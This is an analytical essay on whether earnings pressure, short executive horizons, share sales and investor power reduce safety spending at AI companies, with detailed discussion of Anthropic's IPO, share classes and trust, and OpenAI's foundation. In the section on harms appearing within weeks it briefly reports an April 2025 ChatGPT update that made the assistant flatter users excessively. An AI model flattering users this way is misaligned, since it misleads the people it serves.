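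### Roe's case that the problem is overstated

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that people blame the stock market for problems it did not cause. He points out that corporate research grew relative to the economy as trading sped up, when it should have shrunk if short-term investors were depriving American companies of investment. Investment in factories and equipment did weaken after the 2008 financial crisis, but it also weakened in countries where stock markets have less influence over companies. Roe also argues that critics often mistake selfishness for short-termism. A company that pollutes may be serving its shareholders' long-term interests, because other people bear the harm.

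The Cato Institute (2026) quotes a 2018 review that called the predicted economy-wide effects of short-term corporate incentives "largely undemonstrated, implausible, or untrue". It also cites work by Elliot Tobin and Charles Wang, who found that corporate investment rose by 8% to 10% across 17 countries after governments legalized share buybacks, though critics often treat buybacks as proof that companies hand money to shareholders instead of investing it.

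Roe argues persuasively that quarterly pressure has not crippled the economy. His argument is much weaker evidence about safety budgets, which are far too small to affect national investment figures. Terry's estimated loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be almost impossible to see in national statistics, yet it could come from real cuts at many companies, so Roe and Terry could both be right. Roe's point about selfishness is a bigger problem for the argument about AI, because more patient shareholders would not cure selfishness.

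### The American proposal for half-yearly reports

In May 2026 the SEC proposed, in *Semiannual Reporting (2026)*, to let companies choose to file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly reports, in addition to their annual report. The SEC estimated that the change could save more than $200 million a year in compliance costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). The SEC also hoped to reduce short-termism.

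The change had not taken effect by late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) still described it as a proposal, and the firm expected final rules in early 2027.

Many investors oppose the change. Keep It Quarterly (2026), which campaigns against it, counts more than 200,000 public comments and says that 99% were hostile. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 5,000 in August, while The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* had put the total at roughly 37,000 just before the July deadline. The counts may differ partly because they treat form letters organised by campaigns differently.

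FCLTGlobal (2026), a non-profit that encourages long-term investment, calls the proposal a meaningful step towards reducing short-termism. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) expects it to increase short-termism, arguing that investors would spend the longer gaps between reports guessing how companies were doing and would pay even more attention to short-term movements in the share price.

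The research suggests that the SEC's proposal to make semiannual reporting optional would change little in either direction. The British experience implies that most companies would keep reporting quarterly. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) expect the same from most large and medium-sized American companies, because investors want the figures and lenders often require them. Nasdaq also had its own rule requiring quarterly figures when the SEC made its proposal, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026).

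Even a company that switched might still face much of the pressure. Quarterly reports to the SEC rarely contain new earnings information, according to Rice Business, because companies usually announce their results in a press release first. The proposal would not change those announcements. As long as a company keeps making them, analysts can keep forecasting its results, and managers can keep trying to meet the forecasts.

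Kraft and colleagues' results suggest that a company that stopped publishing quarterly figures might invest more, while the British results suggest little or no change. Neither study measured safety. Caskey and Ozel's injury data and Terry's research data were annual, so they can't show what would happen if the gap between reports grew from three months to six. A manager could still cut safety training in December to meet an annual forecast.

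### What carries over to AI

No published study appears to have tested whether earnings pressure reduces safety spending at AI companies. Such a study would be difficult. Several leading developers have been private for most or all of their existence, with no public quarterly forecasts to meet. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have such forecasts, but they don't report their AI safety spending separately.

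The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites AI as evidence that quarterly reporting is harmless. American companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, chip factories and research while reporting every quarter, and investors have rewarded them with higher valuations. This is good evidence that public companies can make very large long-term investments, but much weaker evidence about safety, partly because accountants treat the two kinds of spending differently. The cost of a $5 billion data centre that lasts ten years is spread over its life, reducing each quarter's profit by about $125 million, while $5 billion of safety research would reduce profit as the company spent it.

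The accounting doesn't fully explain the cuts, since Kraft and colleagues found that companies cut fixed assets too. But investors can also see a data centre and expect it to bring in revenue, whereas cancelled testing is the kind of hidden cut Stein's model predicts.

The injury study is more relevant, because the two causes it identified could easily arise in an AI company. A testing team might have to examine twice as many models before the end of a quarter, or lose the money it uses to hire outside specialists. Either would make the team more likely to miss a fault.

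But the size of this effect can't be applied to rare catastrophes, which provide too few cases to measure it. Thousands of workers are injured every year, and employers must count them, so researchers can detect a 12% difference between groups of companies. Suppose researchers instead studied catastrophes at 868 companies for ten years, half of them under earnings pressure, and each company normally had a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year. If pressure raised that chance by 12%, they would expect about 49 catastrophes in the pressured group and 43 in the other. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. At the same 1% rate, ten AI developers followed for ten years would be expected to have one catastrophe in total.

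It is unclear whether short-term pressure would cut spending on preventing catastrophes more or less than it cuts spending on everyday safety. Injuries cost a company money fairly soon, through lost working time and sometimes higher insurance premiums. If managers cut safety despite those costs, they might cut it further when the harm is unlikely to appear during their time in charge. But a catastrophe might destroy a large company, which one more injured worker won't do, so some executives could protect the budget for preventing catastrophes even while they cut spending on everyday safety.

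Researchers could learn more by studying precautions than by waiting for catastrophes. If AI companies disclosed how long they planned to test each model and how long they tested it, anyone could check whether testing gets shorter as the end of a quarter approaches. For private developers, they could check whether it gets shorter in the weeks before a funding round.

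## Executive turnover, share sales and the length of an executive's horizon

Any executive faces pressure to meet quarterly targets. Turnover adds a different problem, because the executive who made a decision may no longer have much to lose by the time its results are known.

An executive's pay, job and reputation can stop depending on a decision at different times, so the executive's horizon has no single end date. A chief executive might approve a model's release in January 2027 and retire in December 2029. If she sells most of her shares in 2028, she could lose her job over an accident in 2029 but lose very little money. If the company holds back part of her pay until 2033, an accident in 2031 could still cost her money two years after she left. Her reputation could suffer for the rest of her life if somebody connects the accident with her decision.

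### A $200 million programme

Suppose a safety programme costs $200 million and lowers the yearly chance of a $30 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% for ten years. The programme saves an expected $150 million a year, or $1.5 billion over the decade, which is more than seven times its cost.

The executive who decides whether to fund the safety programme will leave in three years and sell her $100 million of shares then. An accident before she sells would make them worthless. The programme lowers the risk of an accident by half a percentage point in each of the three years, so its expected value to her is 1.5% of $100 million, or $1.5 million. If paying for the programme costs her a $5 million bonus, she is on average $3.5 million better off cancelling it.

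Her short stay is only part of the reason. If she kept her shares for all ten years, the programme would be worth about $5 million to her, the same as the bonus. Without the bonus, she might well approve it even with three years left. If the company is worth $30 billion, she owns a three-hundredth of it and bears about $670,000 of the programme's cost, less than half of what she gains over those three years. A founder with a $10 billion stake would gain $150 million over the same period, and would approve the programme despite losing the bonus and bearing a third of the cost.

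The example adds up the yearly chances, which slightly overstates the gain because her shares can become worthless only once. It ignores the time value of money, though at 10% a year the savings would still be worth about $920 million today. It also assumes that the company bears the whole $30 billion, and that she cares only about her own money and not about dismissal, prosecution or the people an accident would hurt. Those other concerns would make her more willing to pay.

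The example's most important assumption is that whoever buys her shares in three years pays nothing extra for the programme. If buyers could verify the programme, they would pay more for a company with seven safer years ahead. Those years are worth about $1.05 billion to the company and $3.5 million to her, which would bring her total gain to $5 million, the same as the bonus. A precaution therefore extends her horizon beyond the day she sells only if investors can see it.

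### How long chief executives stay

Chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had been in the job for a median of 4.8 years in 2022, down from six years in 2013, according to Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay. The average in 2022 was higher, at 7.2 years, because a few people had stayed for decades. These figures count only time served so far. The recruitment firm Russell Reynolds instead measures completed terms, and it found an average of about seven years for chief executives who left large listed companies around the world in 2025.

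If an executive serves seven years and makes decisions evenly over that time, the average decision comes about three and a half years before they leave. Research often takes longer than that to pay off. Du and Lin (2011), in *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions*, cite an estimate that the benefits of research last five to ten years, compared with one to five for advertising.

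### The last years in office

If short horizons lead to cuts, chief executives should spend less on research as they approach retirement. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found this pattern at companies in research-intensive industries. The cuts were smaller where the chief executive owned more of the company's stock.

Later researchers often failed to find the same thing. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Gibbons and Murphy (1992) also expected cuts, since bonuses commonly depended on the year's accounting profit. They were surprised to find that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman (1993) studied changes of chief executive between 1971 and 1989 and, according to Du and Lin, attributed declines in research before a departure to poor company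 performance. A company in trouble may cut research and then replace its chief executive, so a cut can come shortly before a departure even if the chief executive never thought about retirement.

Comparing different executives can make those near retirement appear to have cut research spending when they haven't. For example, a 63-year-old might run a chemicals company that spends 3% of its sales on research, while a 45-year-old runs a software company that spends 12%. The older executive's company spends less, but neither executive has cut anything. Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, found that the evidence for cuts came mostly from such comparisons. When he followed the same chief executives of S&P 1500 companies over time, he found no sign that they reduced research spending before retiring.

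Boards may be preventing some chief executives from cutting research before they leave. Liu and Liu, in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (2020), analysed 13,606 annual observations of S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2011. Chief executives in their last two years were more likely to cut research if they had more power, or if the directors had served for a long time. Liu and Liu also describe work by Shijun Cheng (2004), who found that as chief executives neared retirement, their option grants rose and fell with research spending, which suggests that boards were rewarding those who kept it up.

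On balance, the research on retirement gives only weak support to the claim about short tenures. It may also understate the risk to safety spending. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that research spending is publicly observable, so a board can notice a cut and object. A board would find it much harder to notice that a testing team had examined a model for two weeks instead of four.

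Theory also suggests that executives will manipulate results more near the end of their terms. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* works out the best contract for a company that wants its manager to work hard without manipulating results. The contract defers pay, but manipulation still increases in the manager's final years, when pay has become very sensitive to short-term performance.

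### The date when shares can be sold

Executives usually have to wait several years before they can sell the shares or exercise the options in their pay. When the wait ends, the award "vests", and executives tend to sell some of it because they have too much of their wealth in one company or owe tax on the award.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses vesting dates to measure how much chief executives care about the current share price. Actual share sales would be a poor measure, since an executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. Vesting dates mostly follow a schedule the board set years earlier, so they are unlikely to reflect the company's present prospects.

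The study covers 26,724 quarters in the careers of American chief executives, with pay data from 2006 to 2010. An average of $785,000 of equity vested per quarter, although none vested in 62% of quarters. A rise of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with an extra $140,000 of share sales by the chief executive and slower growth in research and capital spending. The reduction in spending growth was an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company, which had assets of $856 million.

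The chief executives had an opportunity to profit. In the same quarter, analysts raised their earnings forecasts and the company was more likely to announce good news about its earnings. Chief executives concentrated their share sales in a short window just after such announcements. But they also had a reason not to seriously damage the company, because they held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity.

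Edmans and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the link between vesting awards and lower investment. Boards might have scheduled awards to vest when they expected good investments to run out. That would require them to predict a bad quarter years ahead, and the link persisted when the researchers counted only awards at least two years old. Alternatively, concern for the share price might have led chief executives to cut waste, but then other signs of efficiency should have improved too, and they didn't. However, the researchers could measure only how much companies invested, not whether the lost investments were good. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that it is hard to show that such cuts reduce a company's long-term value.

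Researchers have also studied the same question using an accounting rule adopted in 2004. The rule required American companies to count the cost of options as an expense, including options granted earlier that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did this. The deadline depended on when a company's financial year ended, so otherwise similar companies had reason to act in different years.

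Chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78% at these companies, and investment fell by $14 million at the median company. Chief executives whose horizons shortened most cut investment more. Over the next year they exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received. The experiment wasn't perfect, because companies still chose whether to speed up vesting, but their accounting calendars had little to do with whether their research projects were worth funding.

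Neither study measured safety spending, but together they provide better evidence for a horizon effect than the research on retirement does, and they tie the effect to when executives sell their shares. An executive with ten years left in the job may have a very short financial horizon if most of their shares vest this quarter.

### Changing employer before the risk shows

An executive can also escape the results of a decision by taking a job elsewhere. In *Seeking Alpha*, Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2016) model a labour market in which companies compete for talented managers but need time to identify them. They had the financial industry in mind. A trader can take a position that earns steady income until a rare loss wipes it out, and can move to another bank before anyone learns whether the income came from skill or from that risk.

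This example of the model uses invented numbers. Suppose half of all managers are talented, but nobody, including the managers, knows which half. A risky project earns $1 million under a talented manager and $200,000 under an untalented one, while a safe project earns $300,000 under either. Competition forces employers to pay each manager the full amount they expect that manager to earn for them.

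A manager who stays to the end of a risky project reveals their ability. From then on, talented managers earn $1 million, while the others move to safe projects and earn $300,000, for an average of $650,000. A manager who leaves early reveals much less, because the project's outcome may depend more on chance. For example, a good outcome might raise the estimated chance that the manager is talented from 50% to 60%, and a bad one might lower it to 40%. The next employer then assigns the manager another risky project and pays $680,000 after a good outcome or $520,000 after a bad one, for an average of $600,000.

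Leaving therefore costs the manager $50,000 on average but removes the risk of ending up with $300,000, a trade that a cautious manager may accept. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of pay, for example, leaving is as good as a guaranteed $595,000 and staying is as good as a guaranteed $548,000. Companies lose because untalented managers keep running risky projects when they should be running safe ones.

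If managers could not move, an employer could pay everyone $650,000 and use the profits from talented managers to support the rest. Competition prevents this because a rival would hire the talented ones away for $1 million. Acharya and colleagues write that each employer offers other companies' managers an "escape route".

Managers in this model leave to avoid learning how good they are, not to escape a mistake they know about. In an extension of the model, they move less often when some of them already know their ability. The model also depends on an assumption, in the 2012 version by Acharya and colleagues, that when a manager leaves early, the company sells the project and nobody can later tell who started it. An AI company keeps its model running after a manager leaves and usually has records of who approved it, so somebody could still trace a fault. The assumption that the old employer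 cannot take money the manager earns from the new one fits AI companies better.

### Founders and heads of safety

Several heads of AI companies have stayed in their jobs much longer than the average chief executive, or seem likely to. By September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg had run Meta for 22 years. Sam Altman had led OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 after its board dismissed him, and Dario Amodei had led Anthropic since its founding in 2021. Founders may also behave differently from hired managers. Between 1992 and 2013, S&P 1500 companies run by their founders were less likely than others to cut research to meet short-term earnings goals.

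An executive can stay at a company for years without owning a large stake in it. Altman told a United States Senate hearing in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. If so, an accident at that time would have threatened his job and reputation but not a personal shareholding, and the calculation in the $200 million example would not apply to him.

Leaders of safety teams have changed far more often, particularly at OpenAI:

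- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had jointly led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, for about ten months. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.
- **July 2024:** OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry to other research. He had led its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, for about nine months.
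- **August 2024:** John Schulman, who had taken over the leadership of OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left, went to Anthropic.
- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for highly capable AI, resigned, and the company broke up his team.
- **November 2024:** Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, left.
- **July 2025:** Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, another former head of preparedness, was now running OpenAI's recruitment.
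- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned.

These changes don't fit the pattern of an executive who cuts safety spending and leaves before an accident. Heads of safety teams don't usually set their own budgets. Some of those who left went on to do safety work for a rival, and Madry and Quiñonero Candela stayed at OpenAI in other roles.

Rapid turnover among safety leaders can make it harder to hold even a long-serving founder to account. A safety team may warn that a model needs another month of testing, and the chief executive may overrule the team. If the fault appears two years later, whoever led safety at the time is best placed to explain what the company knew. A successor who arrived after the decision may not know that anyone gave a warning.

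Employees of private AI companies can also sell shares before the company goes public. The company invites investors to buy from staff at an agreed price. In late 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, offered to buy about $1.5 billion of OpenAI shares from employees. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of the more than $10 billion in shares that OpenAI had authorised for sale, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was planning a staff share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion.

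The October 2025 sale covered only about 1.3% of OpenAI, so employees and investors as a group still had a lot to lose. But an individual who sells half of a $20 million holding has $10 million that no later accident at the company can take away. These sales may give staff the same kind of incentive that vesting dates give chief executives, since a successful release just before a sale could raise the price. There is no public evidence that this has affected a safety decision. The money could even help safety, because an employee who no longer depends on the company can more easily object or resign.

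### What successors find

Turnover may reveal hidden problems. New chief executives have little reason to defend their predecessor's mistakes, and they benefit from exposing them early, while the predecessor still gets the blame. Michael Weisbach (1995) studied 270 acquisitions by 200 companies. In Du and Lin's summary, a change of chief executive made a company more likely to sell an acquisition that was doing badly and less likely to sell a successful one. This happened after ordinary retirements as well as dismissals. Executives who expect a successor to review their decisions have a reason to be careful until they leave.

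This is a good argument for some turnover. A founder who approved a risky design in 2023 may be slower to question it in 2027 than a newcomer would be. But Weisbach's new chief executives were dealing with businesses that were already losing money. A latent fault in an AI model may cause no losses until the accident, so a successor has to look for it. Even if the successor finds it, the previous executive may have sold their shares years before.

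New chief executives also have short-term incentives. Murphy and Zimmerman found that research spending fell in a new chief executive's first four years. Du and Lin's study of chief executive changes between 1992 and 2004 found higher spending on research and advertising when the board had forced out the previous chief executive, or when the new one's pay included more options. A successor's effect on safety probably depends on why the board made the change and what it pays the successor to do.

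### Harms that appear within weeks

Many AI failures appear too quickly for executives to avoid the consequences by leaving. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. Everyone who had approved the update still worked there. An executive with three years left has nearly as much reason to guard against this kind of failure as one who will stay for thirty.

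Failures that appear soon after release can also warn of ones that would take years to appear. If a company repeatedly releases models with obvious faults, its board has grounds to suspect that its tests also miss less obvious ones, and the board can act while the responsible executives are still in their jobs. But some harms give no early sign. Someone who steals a copy of a model has good reason to keep the theft secret, and a model that behaves well in ordinary use may still help someone plan an attack years after its release.

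The danger might also be concentrated in the near future. Suppose that in the $200 million example, the programme removed the same total risk, but all of that risk fell within the executive's last three years instead of being spread over ten. The programme would then be worth about $5 million to her, as much as if she had kept her shares for the whole decade. Her early departure would no longer matter, but the $5 million bonus would still cancel out that gain.

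## Investors, stock markets and mission safeguards at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private when Trout assessed the industry in December 2025. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI was still private in late November, and observers widely expect it to list in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

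Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have published quarterly results for many years. SpaceX and Anthropic must now do the same, unless the SEC adopts its proposal to allow half-yearly reporting and they choose that option. OpenAI answers to private investors, who can press for growth even without a regular reporting schedule.

### A record sale and a slower quarter

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. That was the most on record for an IPO, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

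Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had added its third-quarter results to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible buyers of its shares. Revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, when it had grown by 144%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented on expensive short contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges from its donations programme, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

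Anthropic's net loss of $23.29 billion is a poor measure of how the business is doing. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares it may have to hand over, and accountants count that increase as a loss. A manager could reduce this loss by making the company less valuable. Investors are therefore likely to pay more attention to revenue growth, which a delayed release would directly reduce.

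Before the listing, some institutional investors told Anthropic to aim for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of the $2 trillion discussed earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Their reasons included volatile markets, political opposition to data centres and doubts about when the big cloud companies would profit from AI. Slower growth may also have mattered, but it wasn't among the reasons reported.

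### Private investors and computing bills

A private company can keep a bad quarter from the public but not from the investors it needs for its next funding round. If those investors value the company at less than in the last round, existing owners have to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount, and employees' shares lose value.

Private investors may also get a seat on the board. Before the IPO, investors who held voting preferred shares elected one of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that terms protecting investors from dilution took effect if Anthropic issued certain kinds of new shares without that director's approval. After the IPO, the founders' votes decide who fills every seat that the company's trust doesn't fill. In this respect, Anthropic's private investors had more formal power than its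 public shareholders have now.

Computing contracts may create more pressure than either group. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months of 30 September 2026, and a total of about $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030. At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments, and it would also have to cover salaries. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Financial Express (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet these commitments.

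A company that delays a model still has to meet its financial commitments. If a three-month safety delay kept Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level when it would otherwise have grown by another 47%, the company would lose about $8 billion of revenue that quarter, while its commitments averaged more than $17 billion a quarter.

Anthropic could easily survive that. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the IPO and private sale added about $105 billion. If the payments were spread evenly within each period, this money would cover them for more than two years without any revenue, though it would leave nothing for other costs. Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments without releasing a model this quarter, but it needs to be a much larger business by about 2029. That gives its executives a reason to avoid delays even if they ignore quarterly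 results.

Amazon and Google can also influence decisions about a delay without a vote, because they are such important partners to Anthropic. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and each supplies Anthropic with computing power. Online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, even though all three companies sell competing models.

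### What Anthropic told investors about its mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty lets directors choose safety over profit in a particular case, but it doesn't specify when they should.

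In its prospectus published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). The mention of long-term interests is important because even an owner who never sells would not knowingly reduce the company's value over its lifetime. Anthropic is claiming the freedom to do so, which it would need to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers.

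Anthropic said one sacrifice it had made was choosing not to build image and video generators, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. This is fairly weak evidence of sacrifice, because that computing power may have helped it build more profitable models.

Companies also use the warnings in a prospectus for legal protection, listing anything that might hurt the share price so that investors can't complain later that they weren't told. Anthropic's list included risks to humanity's survival and losses too large for insurers to cover. The warning about its mission shows that Anthropic wanted to be free to put safety first, but it doesn't show how often the company will do so.

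Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve its own AI. Protection from shareholders does nothing to stop this kind of competitive racing.

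Amodei was more emphatic on the day of the listing, promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement calling the company reckless.

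In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a legal duty to the public. Anthropic's shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and opened 34% above the IPO price. The mission evidently didn't worry buyers much, perhaps because they didn't expect it to cost them much.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic divided votes and money among five classes of share:

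| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, from a single share | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
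| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can direct it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if they can't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the total vote even if the company issues more shares. Each founder also has about 1.6% through Class A shares, so together they can cast about 61%.

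A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. At the offer price, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the IPO and kept roughly $20 billion, including options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion, still enough to make the $200 million safety programme in the earlier example worth funding. They must wait up to a year before selling more, whereas other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

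Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to serve a purpose instead of enriching any beneficiary. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, one of which was empty in October. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they depend on the directors they choose.

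### Who could overrule a costly delay

Suppose tests reveal a serious fault in a new Anthropic model, and fixing it would take three months and cost $8 billion in revenue. The chief executive wants to wait, but public shareholders want the model released. They can't force the company to release it, because the founders and the trust together choose every director. They can sell their shares, which would lower the share price and the value of employees' pay. The chief executive can accept that for as long as the board supports the delay.

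If the chief executive wants to release the model and the trust's four directors want to wait, those four can outvote the other three and order a delay. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but the board can. The trust's directors have a majority only while all four of their seats are filled. One of them resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors on each side, and under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

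According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. So if the founders and employees both wanted the model released, the trust's directors could probably delay it only for a while. The founders could also use this power to prevent a release. If the directors wanted to release the model and the founders thought it was unsafe, the founders could ask the employees to help stop the release.

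This arrangement lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. A founder can lose their place by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct or another specified cause. Five of the seven would have to leave, and The Straits Times' account of the prospectus suggests that successors also count, which could delay the change further. After the 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, and when it ends Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. The whole process takes about 18 months.

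The trust would then still choose four directors, and Class A shareholders would choose the other three. In the first case, shareholders who opposed the delay could replace their three directors but could not outvote the trust's four. In the second case, a chief executive who wanted to release the model could no longer ask the founders and employees to overrule the trust. But if the trust's directors agreed with the shareholders, nobody else would have the votes to insist on waiting. Safety would depend much more on whom the trustees had appointed, perhaps years before.

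Shielding a company's leaders from shareholders doesn't always favour safety. In August 2026 Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, agreed to pay up to $18 billion over harm to children. The Straits Times notes that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise child safety at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution than Zuckerberg did, but they couldn't get the company to adopt it.

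### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit that had controlled it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions and so block a release.

On paper, this is a more direct safeguard than Anthropic's. In the example of the faulty model, OpenAI's committee could stop the release and leave the chief executive in charge of everything else. Anthropic's trustees would have to rely on directors who shared their concern, or replace those who didn't.

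Nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on OpenAI's board. A director who has approved a revenue plan that depends on a new model may later have to decide, on the Foundation's behalf, whether to block that model. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, adds that Altman selected the current board. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) also reports Fried's view that the structure could change if it makes an IPO difficult. OpenAI might then ask the state attorneys general, who agreed to the structure, to modify it.

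### When guardians make things worse

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, warn that mission guardians, people with the power to override investors, can hurt investors and defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. Those directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them.

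In 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, despite Unilever's objections. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money. The next year Unilever overrode the directors by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

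Fried and Reiter use OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as their AI example. At the time, a non-profit board with no duty to increase shareholders' profits controlled OpenAI. The directors said they had lost confidence in Altman, reportedly in part because of concerns about safety. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the board reinstated him after five days.

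The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but it couldn't run an AI company without staff. Directors who had worried about safety lost their seats, and several leading safety researchers later left the company. Fried argues that the directors put investors at risk and "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", though he doesn't call them bad people or claim that they had misjudged Altman.

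The safety researchers might have left anyway. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports. The failed dismissal may have caused that change in priorities, or the change may have begun earlier and helped cause the dismissal. Lasting harm to investors is also hard to find. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion when the board dismissed Altman, and within two years it was worth $500 billion. Fried could reply that investors escaped lasting harm only because the board gave in.

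Three companies are too few to show that guardians usually fail, and guardians' failures are easier to notice than their successes. At Ben & Jerry's, disagreements stayed private for two decades, so outsiders would not know about any sensible compromises the directors won in those years. The same would be true if an AI company's board quietly persuaded its chief executive to test a model for another month.

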